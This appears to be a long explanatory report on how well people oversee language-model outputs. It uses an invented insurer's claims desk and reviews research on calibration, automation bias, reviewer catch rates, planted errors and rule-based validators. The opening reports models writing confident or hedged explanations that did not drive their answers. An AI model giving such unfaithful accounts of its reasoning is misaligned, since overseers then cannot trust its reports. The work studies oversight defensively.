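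When the researchers told the model to sound sure, it wrote that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is false because momentum is conserved, not velocity. When they told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. The answer was correct both times, and neither explanation had influenced it. Reasoning models write intermediate steps that can affect their answers, but the reasons in a finished letter may still be written separately, to fit a decision that software has already made.

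A sound prediction can also rest on something other than the evidence a reader assumes. Arbel and Hoffman found that their models recovered hidden contract terms more often than lawyers did, but they estimate that about two-thirds of this success came from general expectations about how such deals are built, and one-third from the language of the particular contract. Similarly, a model that has learned what late claims usually look like could produce an equally persuasive letter about this claimant without correctly processing her dates.

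### How well readers judge a model's answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap between readers' trust in a model's answers and the model's own probabilities. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, most without expertise in the topics. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's probabilities.

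GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. All three are now old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current products, although readers' habits may have changed less.

The researchers deliberately included questions on which the models were close to guessing, so the models answered only 55, 50 and 63 per cent correctly. This may explain part of the readers' overestimate, because someone used to a model's performance on easier questions would expect higher accuracy.

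One measure, expected calibration error, compares stated confidence with results. The researchers sorted the N answers into M groups by confidence, and for each group B they took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\right|$$

Suppose a handler at the invented insurer rates 100 extracted dates. She is 95 per cent confident in 60 of them, but only 45 (75 per cent) are right, a gap of 20 percentage points. She is 60 per cent confident in the other 40, of which 22 (55 per cent) are right, a gap of 5 points. Her calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 points. By this measure, the participants' confidence was much less accurate than the models' own probabilities for all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants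 mainly overestimated the models' accuracy.

A reader who trusts every answer slightly too much can still be useful if she trusts wrong answers less than correct ones. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If the handler rates two correct dates 90 and 60, and two wrong dates 80 and 50, the correct date is rated higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong date, so her score is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

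| Source of the answers | Model's own probabilities | Readers of its default explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. The software therefore held useful information about which answers to doubt, but the default explanations did not convey it.

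Longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging whether they were correct. In another experiment with 179 of the participants, long explanations of GPT-3.5's answers were typically 115 words and short ones 34. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Yet they scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The researchers' statistical test suggests this difference is due to chance.

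If a manager at the claims desk asked the model for fuller reasons to help claimants and handlers judge its decisions, these results suggest that both groups would trust the decisions more but judge them no better.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Explanations can also lower readers' confidence when they express doubt. In the same experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". For all three models, readers' confidence was lowest with "not sure", higher with "somewhat sure" and highest with "sure".

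The researchers then used the existing ratings to simulate the effect of matching the phrase to the model's probability. They set two thresholds, so that a low probability was matched with "not sure", a middling one with "somewhat sure" and a high one with "sure". They kept only the ratings in which the reader had happened to see the matching phrase. In this selection, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. No new group of readers saw the matched wording throughout.

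The matched wording did not help participants give better answers of their own. They could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to replace it. A warning is more useful when the reader can act on it, as at the claims desk, where anyone who doubts the date of the 21st can check the claimant's letter.

The improvement also depends on tying the phrase to the probability. Steyvers and colleagues could produce "I am sure" and "I am not sure" for the same answer just by changing the instruction. An insurer that only told its model to sound modest would lower readers' trust in correct dates as well as wrong ones. To do better, it would need access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer, and it would have to test on its own letters whether misread dates come with low probabilities.

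### Readers who reject a sound answer

People can trust a model too little as well as too much. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

Out of every 100 times that participants overruled the model, they therefore abandoned about 39 correct answers, corrected about 33 wrong ones, and replaced about 28 wrong answers with other wrong ones. They did better than chance, since random picks among the three remaining options would have corrected only about 20. But they still lost slightly more correct answers than they gained, and their overall accuracy ended one or two percentage points below that of the models.

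These readers needed to know which answers to distrust, so advice to trust the model less would not have helped them much. Indiscriminate distrust may also do more harm as models improve. In Arbel and Hoffman's study, the models predicted contract terms so much more accurately than lay readers that a lay reader who preferred their own prediction whenever the two disagreed would usually have been wrong. Arbel and Hoffman did not test whether people would accept the models' predictions.

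### Whether plausible text can stand in for judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than errors of trust. They define "epistemia" as a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluating whether something is true, so that readers feel they know something without having judged it.

A language model chooses likely continuations of a text, and nothing in that choice separates true ones from false ones. Search engines used to return several documents and leave the reader to compare them and decide what to believe. A generative model returns one finished answer, which may leave out any disagreement between sources. Because readers take fluency and confidence as signs of reliability, they can skip the comparison without noticing.

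Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Epistemia can occur even when the answer is correct, because the reader still has not evaluated it. They trace epistemia to seven differences between human and machine judgement.

| Difference | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
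| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a whole situation | Cut a string into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, intuitions and learned concepts | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and alternatives | Depend on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Always produce an output |
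| Value | Make judgements that carry real stakes for them | Predict tokens with nothing at stake |

Some of these matter directly to the claimant. A handler who finds two dates in a muddled letter can notice that she is unsure, leave the field blank and telephone. She can also care whether the claimant loses money, and expect consequences for herself if she is careless.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, however, overstate the limits on metacognition when they write that models cannot track the reliability of their own representations. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the probabilities separated right from wrong answers with scores of about 0.75. A probability may not be the same as noticing a doubt, but the difference matters little to the insurer, which can program the workflow to send low-probability dates to a person.

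Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about epistemia but object that some of the contrast between human and model comes from how the comparison behind it was set up. The table includes the human's body, history, colleagues and institutions, but leaves out the documents, interfaces, users and organisations that surround the model in practice.

They add that the table presents people too favourably, since people also mistake correlation for cause, are confident when they shouldn't be and fail to suspend judgement. Human knowledge is reliable largely because practices such as written records, replication and hostile review catch these failures. Instruments such as telescopes and databases already contribute to that knowledge without understanding anything, and researchers rely on them within procedures that control their use.

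On this view, assessment should cover the whole practice, from the prompt through interpretation and verification to the consequences. Cabitza and Colombo compare two clinicians who use the same model. One consults it alone. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. The system also requires the clinician to verify each statement before it enters the medical record. The model lacks the same human capacities in both cases, but the second clinician can trace claims to their sources and has a defined duty to check them.

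Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that adding retrieval, tools and memory to a model makes it more convincing without giving it any means of knowing. Cabitza and Colombo answer that such additions would never give the model beliefs, and are valuable for what they let people check.

The reply is persuasive about where to look. The seven differences do not imply that an insurer should refuse to use a model for reading dates. But the worry remains, because the clinician's safeguard works only if the clinician verifies the statements, and fluent text may weaken that step. A workflow can require verification but give the person responsible only five minutes to check a letter that reads well. Neither paper measures how often fluent text weakens verification.

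The dispute is also relevant to who is accountable for a misleading impression. Cabitza and Colombo point out that designers choose whether to present the same output as a provisional summary with its sources or as a finished answer. At the claims desk, somebody either approved the phrases "Our records show" and "We have considered your account carefully" or allowed a model to write them unchecked.

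### Impersonal wording and disclosure labels

If first-person prose suggests an author, removing it might weaken that impression. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) proposes seven rules for a model's output, which prohibit the first person, expressions of feeling, hedging, implied preferences, references to earlier conversation, chatty phrasing and social pleasantries. For example, a model should write "The test fails" instead of "Unfortunately, the test fails".

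Miller tested the rules on Claude Sonnet 4 with 30 software-development tasks. Each task was a two-turn conversation, run 13 times with the rules and 13 times without, for a total of 780 conversations. With the rules, phrases that suggested a human author fell from 1,233 to 33, and the average conversation shrank from 528 words to 267. The software detected no prohibited phrases in about 93 per cent of the conversations with the rules.

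The trial shows that a written instruction can change this model's style. Miller did not assess whether the shorter answers were as good, or whether readers checked them more carefully, and calls the effect on readers the most pressing open question. The reduction in length is promising because Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted longer explanations more, without good reason. The ban on hedging needs more care, since expressions of doubt that matched the model's probabilities helped readers in the same study. Miller's rules allow plain statements such as "unverified", which might serve the same purpose if something in the workflow determines when the model should use them.

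Impersonal wording may also lead readers to mistake text for a computed result instead of an expert's opinion. One of Miller's examples changes "I verified that the test passes" to "The test passes". The new sentence no longer implies a conscientious colleague, but it looks more like an instrument reading, and a model can write it without running any test. Similarly, "Date of notification: 21st" removes the sympathetic author from the insurer's letter but looks like a database entry.

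A label such as "AI generated this letter" can correct the belief that a person wrote it, but readers who know the source may still trust the text too much. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants knew they were judging a language model's answers and still overestimated its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The experiments had no comparison group that was unaware of the source, so they do not rule out some benefit from a label. A label could even strengthen the belief that a date in the letter is a computed result if the reader expects computers to be accurate.

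A label on the whole letter also doesn't show the claimant which part is wrong. Cabitza and Colombo ask designers to keep generated text distinguishable from the evidence behind it, and to let readers find the relevant passage. The insurer could do this by printing the claimant's own sentence, "I notified you on the 12th", beside the extracted date. She would then see the mistake at once, whatever she believed about computers.

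## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

The handler is the last person who can find the mistake before the claimant does, unless the hypothetical insurer prints the claimant's own sentence beside the date. The five handlers together have about 750 hours a month for review after breaks, meetings and telephone calls, or 4.5 minutes for each of the 10,000 claims.

Suppose 1 per cent of the model's drafts contain a wrong date, which is about the highest rate that a clean test of 300 letters leaves plausible. If N is the number of drafts, e the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong drafts that the handlers stop, the number of wrong letters that reach claimants is

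$$N \times e \times (1-c)$$

Of the 100 wrong letters each month, 10 go out if handlers catch 90 per cent, and 50 go out if they catch 50 per cent. The insurer can estimate e by testing the model, but it has no figure for c unless it also tests its handlers.

### Noticing, checking, disagreeing and acting

To stop a wrong letter, the handler has to notice that something may be wrong, check the letter against a source, decide that the model is mistaken, and be able to do something about it.

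She can notice an error only if something in the draft looks wrong. A date in the future or a stranger's name would stand out, but "the 21st" doesn't, and it agrees with everything else in the draft, including "six days after the deadline". The only evidence against it is in the claimant's letter, so reading the draft more carefully would not reveal the error. Missing facts are even harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, observes that nothing on the page needs correcting, so the reader has to recognise what is absent.

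Checking takes time, access to the source and the ability to understand it. If it takes five minutes to read a letter and note the date, doing so for all 10,000 would take 833 hours, which is more than the handlers' total working time. Some reviewers can't check at all. One physician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* assumed that the tool accurately recorded visits held in languages the physician did not speak. Research summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, suggests that people generally defer to a system more as its output gets harder to verify.

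Even with the letter open, the handler may accept the model's answer. She might assume that it found a second date further down, or that a colleague has already checked. Managers can also discourage disagreement. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth measured staff on how closely patients' stays in rehabilitation matched the estimates of a predictive tool called nH Predict. The tool is not a language model, but a handler whose appraisal depended on agreeing with a language model would have the same reason to sign.

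Reviewers can also reject advice they should have taken. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model alone did better than 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but giving them its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, calls this "automation neglect".

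Finally, the handler needs a way to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control to carry it out. A handler has that control if she can reopen the extracted date, but not if her screen offers only "sign" and "return to queue" and the queue sends the same date through the same engine. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which creates an illusion of human control.

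They also cite Green (2022), who studied policies that require human oversight, for the point that effective oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. The claims desk would be one of them if the insurer's policy required a handler to check every date against the letter. The insurer could record 10,000 signatures a month, but its handlers don't have enough hours to do the checks those signatures are supposed to represent.

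Reviewers can miss many errors even when each step of the review is fairly reliable. If each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten when the steps before it have succeeded, reviewers catch about 66 per cent of the wrong letters (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and 34 go out each month.

### Automation bias, vigilance and anchoring

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, and others later documented it in medicine. It can lead people to do something wrong because a machine suggested it, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

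*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
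|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The participants could see the evidence against each wrong suggestion on the screen. Experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The suggestions were categories rather than prose, so the experiment doesn't show whether fluent text makes the bias worse. The review considers this effect plausible but found no direct test of it.

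Vigilance, the ability to keep looking for something that seldom appears, tends to fall over long periods of monitoring, and people are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Each handler at the invented desk signs about 95 letters a working day, of which on average one is wrong. She may go several days without seeing an error she can recognise, and each such day strengthens her expectation that the next letter is fine, which is correct 99 times in 100. If the insurer improves the model so that it misreads one letter in 1,000, she will see about two wrong letters a month, and her attention may fall further. The desk would still send out fewer wrong letters than before unless its handlers' catch rate collapsed. Even if they caught nothing, it would send out ten a month, the same number as with the weaker model and a catch rate of 90 per cent.

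Experiments on automation bias usually include frequent errors because researchers need enough of them to count. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the later suggestions wrong, compared with the 1 per cent assumed at the desk. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches an error after a week of signing sound letters.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A handler who reads "21st" in the draft and then opens the claimant's letter is likely to look for the 21st. If the letter also says that the claimant flew home on the 21st, the handler may find the number, feel reassured and close the file. A finished draft can also anchor the handler's judgement of the whole case, because it presents facts already selected as relevant.

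*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with the help of AI. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, participants deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

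### Trials of people checking a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested how well physicians resist wrong advice from a language model. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using such models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

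Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group they were marking. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

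Those averages understate the damage in the three cases with errors, because they also include three cases that were the same for both groups. If all six cases were equally hard and the whole fall in first-choice accuracy came from the three with errors, accuracy on those three was about 62 per cent. That figure still includes people who never saw the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

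Every physician in the trial worked with a model, so it shows how much worse they did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without advice, and wrong recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below it. The Pakistani researchers also didn't include physicians without the training, so their result shows only that the training was not enough, not that it was useless.

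Xu and colleagues found a more encouraging result for primary care physicians, whose diagnostic accuracy held steady even when the AI's advice was bad and its explanation convincing. A language model's explanation improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Medical students, who had some of the knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu interprets this to mean that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas a less experienced reader treats it as part of the evidence.

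The two studies used different tasks, advice and participants, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Xu's interpretation is discouraging for the claims desk. A physician can judge an AI's diagnosis of a rash by looking at the photograph. A travel insurance handler's expertise might help her catch a misread policy condition, but however experienced she is, she can't know which day a claimant telephoned without checking the letter.

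Reviewers may do well at catching mistakes that conflict with something they can easily check. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Six readings of a single error are too few to estimate a catch rate. The audit also found six omissions, but 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those cases left out the same item. Some omissions that an auditor counts as the model's errors are therefore ordinary human practice.

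### What approval rates reveal

An insurer can easily collect the approval rate, the share of drafts that handlers sign unchanged, but a manager could not tell from that figure alone whether handlers were reviewing drafts well or not at all. If 1 per cent of drafts were wrong, a perfect handler would approve 99 per cent of all drafts, one who caught half the errors would approve 99.5 per cent, and one who signed everything would approve 100 per cent.

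In medical practice, reviewers do not seem to approve models' drafts blindly, at least for some tasks. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of models that draft replies to patients' messages. In live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they did use. The edits show that clinicians engaged with the text, but many may concern tone or length, and a clinician who rewrites part of a draft can still miss a wrong dose elsewhere in it.

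*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. Forty-four per cent said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documentation. Forty-one per cent corrected nearly all of it, while 16 per cent corrected a tenth of it or less. These are the doctors' own estimates and can include only the errors they noticed, so a doctor who never checked the notes would report that the tool was very accurate.

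Thorough review also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, the same time a handler is allowed for an entire claim. It also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. People can remove most errors from a draft when it contains many and they have time to look for them.

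Faster drafting can reduce the time reviewers have to check each document. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report that industry panellists told their business students that someone with little knowledge of a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Tate and Yang estimate that the person creating a document used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the reviewer 20 per cent, and that these shares have now reversed. Some reviewers cope by leaving some problems uncorrected. When experts leave, firms may replace them with junior staff who are more willing to trust the text and sign it off quickly. This is commentary based on a panel and conversations with firms, and the percentages are not measurements, but the mechanism would apply to any team whose staffing is set by how fast the model writes.

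### Strengthening the check on a single case

If a finished draft anchors the reviewer, she could form her own view before seeing it. At the claims desk, the handler would read the letter and enter the date before seeing the model's. A simple program would compare the two dates and stop the claim if they differed, so she wouldn't have to spot the difference herself.

The evidence for this order is mixed, though Xu and colleagues' finding supports it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own diagnosis with the physician's. Physicians using conventional resources averaged 75 per cent, those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85 per cent, and those who gave their own opinion first averaged 82 per cent. The difference between the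 two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that gave their own first, a statistically significant difference.

Nobody planted errors in that trial, and the model alone scored higher than physicians working without it. Deferring to a model that is usually right raises the average score, so the result doesn't show whether physicians catch more of its mistakes when they answer before or after seeing its opinion. When physicians answered first, the model's opinion improved their scores on diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered them in 12.

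Everett and colleagues also found anchoring in the other direction. When physicians went first, the model could see their answers as it prepared its supposedly independent list of diagnoses. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. An insurer that adopted this remedy should therefore hide the handler's date from the model, or the two may agree only because the model was anchored to that date. The insurer would also need the 833 hours, so it could use the remedy only for some claims.

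Another approach is to tell reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating from the average of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

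Among these trials, this is the most direct evidence that a remedy helps people resist a wrong answer. However, the interval is wide, and because the physicians received both cues together, the trial can't show which one worked. The insurer could imitate the traffic light by having several models read each letter and marking the date red when they disagree. This would catch errors only when the models made different mistakes. If they all misread muddled handwriting the same way, the date would be marked green, and a handler who had learned to rely on the light might be less likely to open the letter than if there were no light.

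Planting errors in the work is meant to keep reviewers alert. The insurer could add 100 drafts with known wrong dates to the month's work, 20 for each handler, which would double the number of errors they meet. None of the trials above tested whether this keeps reviewers alert, so the case for using it that way is weak. Planted errors are more useful for measuring the missing catch rate. If the handlers caught 50 of the 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent. For an individual handler who caught 10 of her 20, the range would be about 27 to 73 per cent, which is too wide to judge her by.

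The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they were as obvious as a date in the year 2062, the test would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The insurer's software also needs a rule that holds back every planted letter, or some claimants will receive refusals written as tests.

### Looking across many cases

Some errors can't be seen in a single case, however well the reviewer works. The compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari described one in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a 2026 article in Pharmaceutical Online. A European drug manufacturer had built an AI tool to classify deviations from its approved manufacturing procedures. The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk level. Each proposal looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it.

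During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client sorted the results by site. The tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low, though some should have been rated high risk. It had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It looked for words from its training data, such as "sterile", and gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find them. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

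This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, without figures, and Bhandari doesn't say what kind of model the tool used. It still explains why more careful reviewers might not have helped. A medium rating is normal for a single deviation, so the quality team had no reason to question it, but it was unusual that a whole site never had a high one.

A similar fault could arise at the invented insurer if the model read American dates in the British order. If a traveller from Ohio dated the report of a loss "3/4", meaning 4 March, the model would read it as 3 April. Each refusal would look like an ordinary late claim. But if the insurer normally refused 5 per cent of claims for lateness, and a monthly table showed that it had refused 60 of 400 claims from American travellers, or 15 per cent, somebody would have a reason to open the letters. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish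 real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over days or weeks and change the system.

Reviewers can find errors by looking at trends only when the errors cluster in a group that someone thought to count. If a claimant's date is changed from the 12th to the 21st, hers may be the only such error that month, and it would not show up in any table.

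Random sampling doesn't depend on clusters. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool to help create 7,545 clinic notes over two months. They formally evaluated 356 of the notes (4.7 per cent) for inventions, omissions and other errors. The insurer could similarly have a senior handler compare 200 signed letters a month with the claimants' originals, which would take about 17 hours.

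If 50 wrong letters a month were getting past the handlers, that sample would contain one of them on average, and none in 37 per cent of months. Over a year, the insurer would get a reasonable estimate of how many errors the handlers miss. But the sample would find only about one wrong letter in 50, so hardly any of the affected claimants would benefit. A manager can learn from sampling that the desk needs changing, but someone still has to make the changes.

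### Placing people where their decision counts

The social-science experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that when people review work can matter as well as how carefully they review it. The workflow used fixed code for calculations and had three gates, where a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. The person made the first two decisions before they could see the final estimates, so an attractive result could not influence those decisions.

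In one run, the workflow was meant to estimate how a Chinese rural health-insurance scheme affected inflammation in the body. The method assumed that insured villagers and the city dwellers used for comparison had followed similar trends before the scheme began. A fixed statistical test showed that they had not. The language models reviewing the draft at first understated the problem and proposed partial repairs. The researcher at the final gate refused to approve publication.

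Here a rule-based test flagged the problem, and the person decided what the result meant and had the authority to stop the work. The claims handler is in a much worse position because she receives a finished letter with no test result and has to question it unprompted.

To separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code, Zhu and colleagues ran a further 80 trials.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
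|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data processing | 20% of runs failed | 35% of runs failed |
| No fixed code for data processing | 45% of runs failed | 70% of runs failed |

Failures were less common with the gates in both rows, but each cell had only 20 runs. The first row compares four failures with seven, a gap that chance could easily produce. The scoring also favours the gates, because a run counted as a success when a person found a serious flaw and withheld approval, while runs without gates had no opportunity to stop. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep bad studies out of print. An insurer can't count a letter it holds back as a success in the same way, because the claimant is still waiting for a decision.

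The gates did not catch everything either. In the main experiment, 35 per cent of the runs with fixed code and gates still fell short of the standard for establishing cause and effect. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at each gate or what they looked at, so the experiment is better evidence for the arrangement as a whole than for any particular way of reviewing.

The claims desk could make a comparable change by having the handler check the extracted date before the rules engine uses it, instead of checking the finished letter. The screen would show the date beside the sentence it came from, and the handler would check whether the sentence gives that date. If each check took 20 seconds, checking all 10,000 claims would take about 56 hours of staff time. Software could confirm that the sentence appears in the claimant's letter, but when a letter mentions several dates,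 somebody would still have to read the rest of it to check that the model had chosen the right sentence.

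## Dividing the work among rules, model and people

The hypothetical insurer could reorder the work so that a handler checks the date before the rules engine uses it. It could also change what the model may hand over. At present the model passes on only a date, and nothing compares it with the letter. *Hybrid AI Patterns*, by researchers at the University of St. Gallen, describes designs in which a model's answer never takes effect by itself. A rule triggers a request to the model, software stores the reply, and another rule determines whether the proposed answer is accepted.

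### Four arrangements

| The model's task | What it passes on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | A question in a fixed form | The rules decide the case |
| Extract | Facts with quotations | The rules accept the facts and decide the case |
| Draft | A text or an argument | A validator admits or rejects the draft |
| Propose | A suggestion with reasons | A person chooses |

Suppose a claimant asks whether it is too late to claim for a stolen camera. A language model translates her question into one of a few permitted requests, such as "check deadline", and fills in the policy number. Software rejects the request if any field contains a value that isn't permitted. The rules engine then decides, the model puts the decision into a sentence, and software checks that the sentence contains the right decision word. *Hybrid AI Patterns* warns that a simple search for "admitted" also matches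 "not admitted". A mistranslated question is harder to catch, because the claimant gets a correct answer to something she didn't ask. The main safeguard is to show her the request in plain words.

When extracting facts from a document, the model returns each fact with the words that support it. Software checks whether those words occur in the document, and a rule accepts or rejects the fact and stores the reason. The St. Gallen researchers tested this on 100 agreements. A model working alone at a low effort setting got none of six complete lists right, while the combination answered all ten questions correctly. Extracting the facts cost 43.6 cents once, and each question to the model alone cost 1.2 cents. If answers from the stored facts were free, the extraction would pay for itself after about 36 questions.

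When a model writes a draft, the validator can reject it and send it back with the fault named, up to a limited number of times. In the researchers' tests with drafted rules, the model fixed the fault at the first request in five of ten runs when the message only named the missing punctuation mark, and in all ten when the message explained the fix. In a stricter design, the model writes the words around a gap, and a rule inserts the date or amount. This would prevent the model from changing a date in the refusal letter, but the date could still be wrong if the model had extracted it incorrectly earlier.

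In the fourth arrangement, the rules decide the cases they cover. A model assesses the rest and sends its assessment as a note to a person, who makes the decision. Every case the rules don't decide goes to a person, regardless of the model's stated confidence. The researchers ran one demonstration of this design and have not measured its accuracy. If the person reads the note before the case, it may anchor her judgement.

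### When the combination helps

*Hybrid AI Patterns* also reports cases where a model alone did as well or better. On a simple review of five documents, it was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents a case, compared with 0.72 cents for the combination. The researchers ran synthetic intake interviews of up to 96 questions. With up to 48 questions, a reasoning model that applied the rules from its instructions was right in at least 58 of 60 runs. It was right in 39 of 60 runs at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. When rules chose each question and decided the result, all 770 runs were correct.

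The insurer's payment rule has only five conditions, so these results give the insurer little reason to expect better accuracy from a separate engine. A better reason to use one is that the insurer needs to show how it reached each decision. The researchers also count this as a reason to combine rules with a model. Their other reasons include actions that must never happen, totals or lists over many items, and rules that people must be able to test before changing them.

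In a telephone-triage experiment, combining a model with fixed rules brought no lasting gain in accuracy, but a good record let people find out why the combination was failing. With 14 simulated callers, the model alone was initially right in 274 of 280 runs, and the combination in 243. The researchers used the stored verdicts and reasons to trace the combination's errors to a single cause, which they corrected in one place. The combination then got 278 of 280 right, and 199 of 200 with new callers, about the same as the model alone.

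Most of the St. Gallen measurements use synthetic cases and one family of models. The researchers did not measure seven of the thirteen patterns themselves, and for two of those they rely on figures from hackathon teams without rerunning the measurements.

### A validator that asks for evidence

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a stricter validator for drafts. The model must produce a graph instead of free prose. Some nodes contain claims, such as "the claimant notified the insurer after the deadline". Others contain rules, evidence, assumptions, degrees of uncertainty or the reasoning that connects one claim to another.

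A fixed program then applies five checks:

- Every claim has at least one link to evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
- Every piece of evidence comes from an approved kind of source.
- The argument includes every step the procedure requires.
- No two claims conflict without the graph showing the conflict.
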